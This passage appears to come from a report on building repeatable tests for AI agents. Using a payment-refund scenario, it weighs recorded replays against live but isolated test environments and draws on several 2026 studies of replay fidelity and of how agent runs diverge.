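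AgentCheck would need some additions for the refund test. Its recording run makes real calls, so it would pay a real refund, and Mazumder and Lia advise using read-only or isolated servers. When the confirmation is lost and the agent reads the order a second time to check, that call isn't in the record and goes to the live system. The agent will probably find the refund from the recording run if the tester hasn't reset the system, and will find none if the tester has, so the reset would determine which version of the test the agent takes. AgentCheck also injects one failure at a time and changes replies without killing programs, so the killed session needs separate software.

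### Realism against repeatability

Replaying more of a run from a record makes a test more repeatable, but recorded replies can't change in response to what the agent does. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) recorded six incidents, including a refund whose amount was taken from the order number. They then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools and checked whether replaying the incidents would reveal them. When every reply came from the record, the tests caught none of the alterations, because the tools never ran. When the tools ran live and only the first model reply came from the record, the tests caught 51, including every alteration that let the original harmful action through. Fixed programs stood in for the models, so this is evidence about the test method, not about any agent. A refund test that only replays recorded replies would likewise miss a duplicate payment, because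 no second payment can appear in its records.

A recording of one agent's run is also a poor basis for testing another. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), Gonuguntla stopped coding agents partway through their tasks, rebuilt the files by repeating the recorded commands, and let either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch to a different model, only 3% to 8% of the later recorded states matched the new run. Even when the same model continued, the share was 27% for one model and 74% for the other. Both were small Qwen models that rarely solved the tasks, so the numbers may not apply to stronger agents, but any agent that reacts to its tools will diverge from the recording at some point.

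The rebuilding reproduced the recorded results of the commands in 707 of 708 attempts. This suggests a compromise for the refund, in which testers use a recording to bring every agent to the same point, just before the refund call or just after the crash, and then let it act on a live but isolated shop. For the killed session, every agent would then resume from the same saved conversation, though each would be continuing work that another agent had begun. Testers can measure how much that matters by including runs in which an agent continues its own work.

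An isolated shop can still differ between runs unnoticed. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Only 42 matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the text about when a login expires, but in four runs the output and verdict matched while the database did not. The refund test therefore needs to fix the random seed, restore the payment records before every run, and compare the records as well as the text.

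A simulated payment service fails only in the ways its designers thought of, so it can miss the undocumented delays, odd error messages and multi-tool outages that occur in real services. Testers can narrow the gap by copying error texts and delays from production logs, and by running a smaller set of trials in the payment company's own test environment. Those trials will be harder to repeat, so they are better for finding failures to add to the controlled test than for ranking agents.
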